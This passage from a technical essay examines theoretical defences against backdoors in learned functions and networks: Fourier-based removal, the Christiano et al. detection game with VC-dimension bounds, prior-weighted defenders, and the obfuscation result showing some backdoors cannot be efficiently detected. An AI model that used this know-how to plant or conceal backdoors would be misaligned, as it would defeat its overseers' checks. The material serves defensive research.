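This can remove the 20-bit trigger. If all strings are equally likely, adding that trigger changes each coefficient by at most about 0.002. A function of degree d with outputs of +1 or −1 has no non-zero coefficient smaller than 2^(1−d), so the theorem's conditions hold if the true function has degree 7 or less. Only the true function has to be simple, so the suspect model can have any degree, unlike under the hard restriction discussed earlier.

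Spectral bias doesn't supply that assumption, because these theorems depend on the true labels and on inputs spread uniformly over a known domain. Photographs are not uniformly distributed, and "stop sign" is unlikely to be a low-degree polynomial in the pixels. Some assumption about the task is still necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, without one, cleaning a model through queries is in general no easier than training a new one.

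### Defence and learnability

The ARC result about majority votes, described in the first section, has a full treatment by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They define a game for a class of functions with two possible outputs:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
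3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* reverses the roles, with nature setting the distribution and the attacker picking the input.

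With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, ε is one in a million, and each voting model learns from about 200,000 of the suspect function's answers. Each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input that the attacker changed. If it includes none, the model's prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The majority vote brings the overall error to about 1.5%. But if the VC dimension is a billion, as it could be for a large network, VC × ε is 1,000, and in the worst case the defender can only guess.

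A soft bias doesn't lower the VC dimension. However, Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who starts with a prior P, which assigns a probability to every function in the class. This defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

P(h) × exp(−m × the share of inputs on which h and the suspect function disagree),

and flags the input if h disagrees with the suspect function there. The number m controls how closely h must follow the suspect function.

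If the prior gives the original function a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is roughly the length in bits of the function's description, their lemmas imply an error rate of at most about 3.8Kε for the best choice of m. For a million-bit function and a trigger that affects one input in a billion, the error is at most 0.4%. A preference for simple functions can therefore guarantee a low error rate, even though it rules nothing out. But if the trigger affects one input in a million, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% would require an original function no longer than about 2,700 bits.

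This guarantee needs more than the bias observed in trained networks. The trigger must be random, and the defender must be able to draw functions from the weighted distribution, which could take an enormous amount of computation. The defender also needs a prior that gives the original function enough probability. Experiments on sine waves show which patterns networks learn first, but they don't provide the probabilities for such a prior.

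### When the defender has limited time

Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, an efficient defender can protect that class against backdoors. The defender uses the learning algorithm to train models that vote.

Defending against a backdoor can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all strings are equally likely, the defender only has to flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. At most about 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or more. If the original tree reaches a shallower leaf on the trigger, the backdoored tree must reach one at depth 20 or more. Otherwise, the two trees together would check fewer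 than 40 bits of the trigger, and they would disagree on every string that matches it on those bits, which is more than one string in 2⁴⁰.

Networks are a harder case because they can represent any logical circuit. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all circuits of moderate size. In the proof, the original circuit is an obfuscated function whose outputs look random without a secret key. The attacker changes the function's output only on the trigger, then obfuscates the result. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can detect the change only barely better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time could detect it easily, because the change affects so few inputs.

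Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but Christiano and colleagues think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They note that a defender who had the original secret key could easily find the trigger. A developer who trains a model in-house has comparable information, because they can inspect the data and every step of training.
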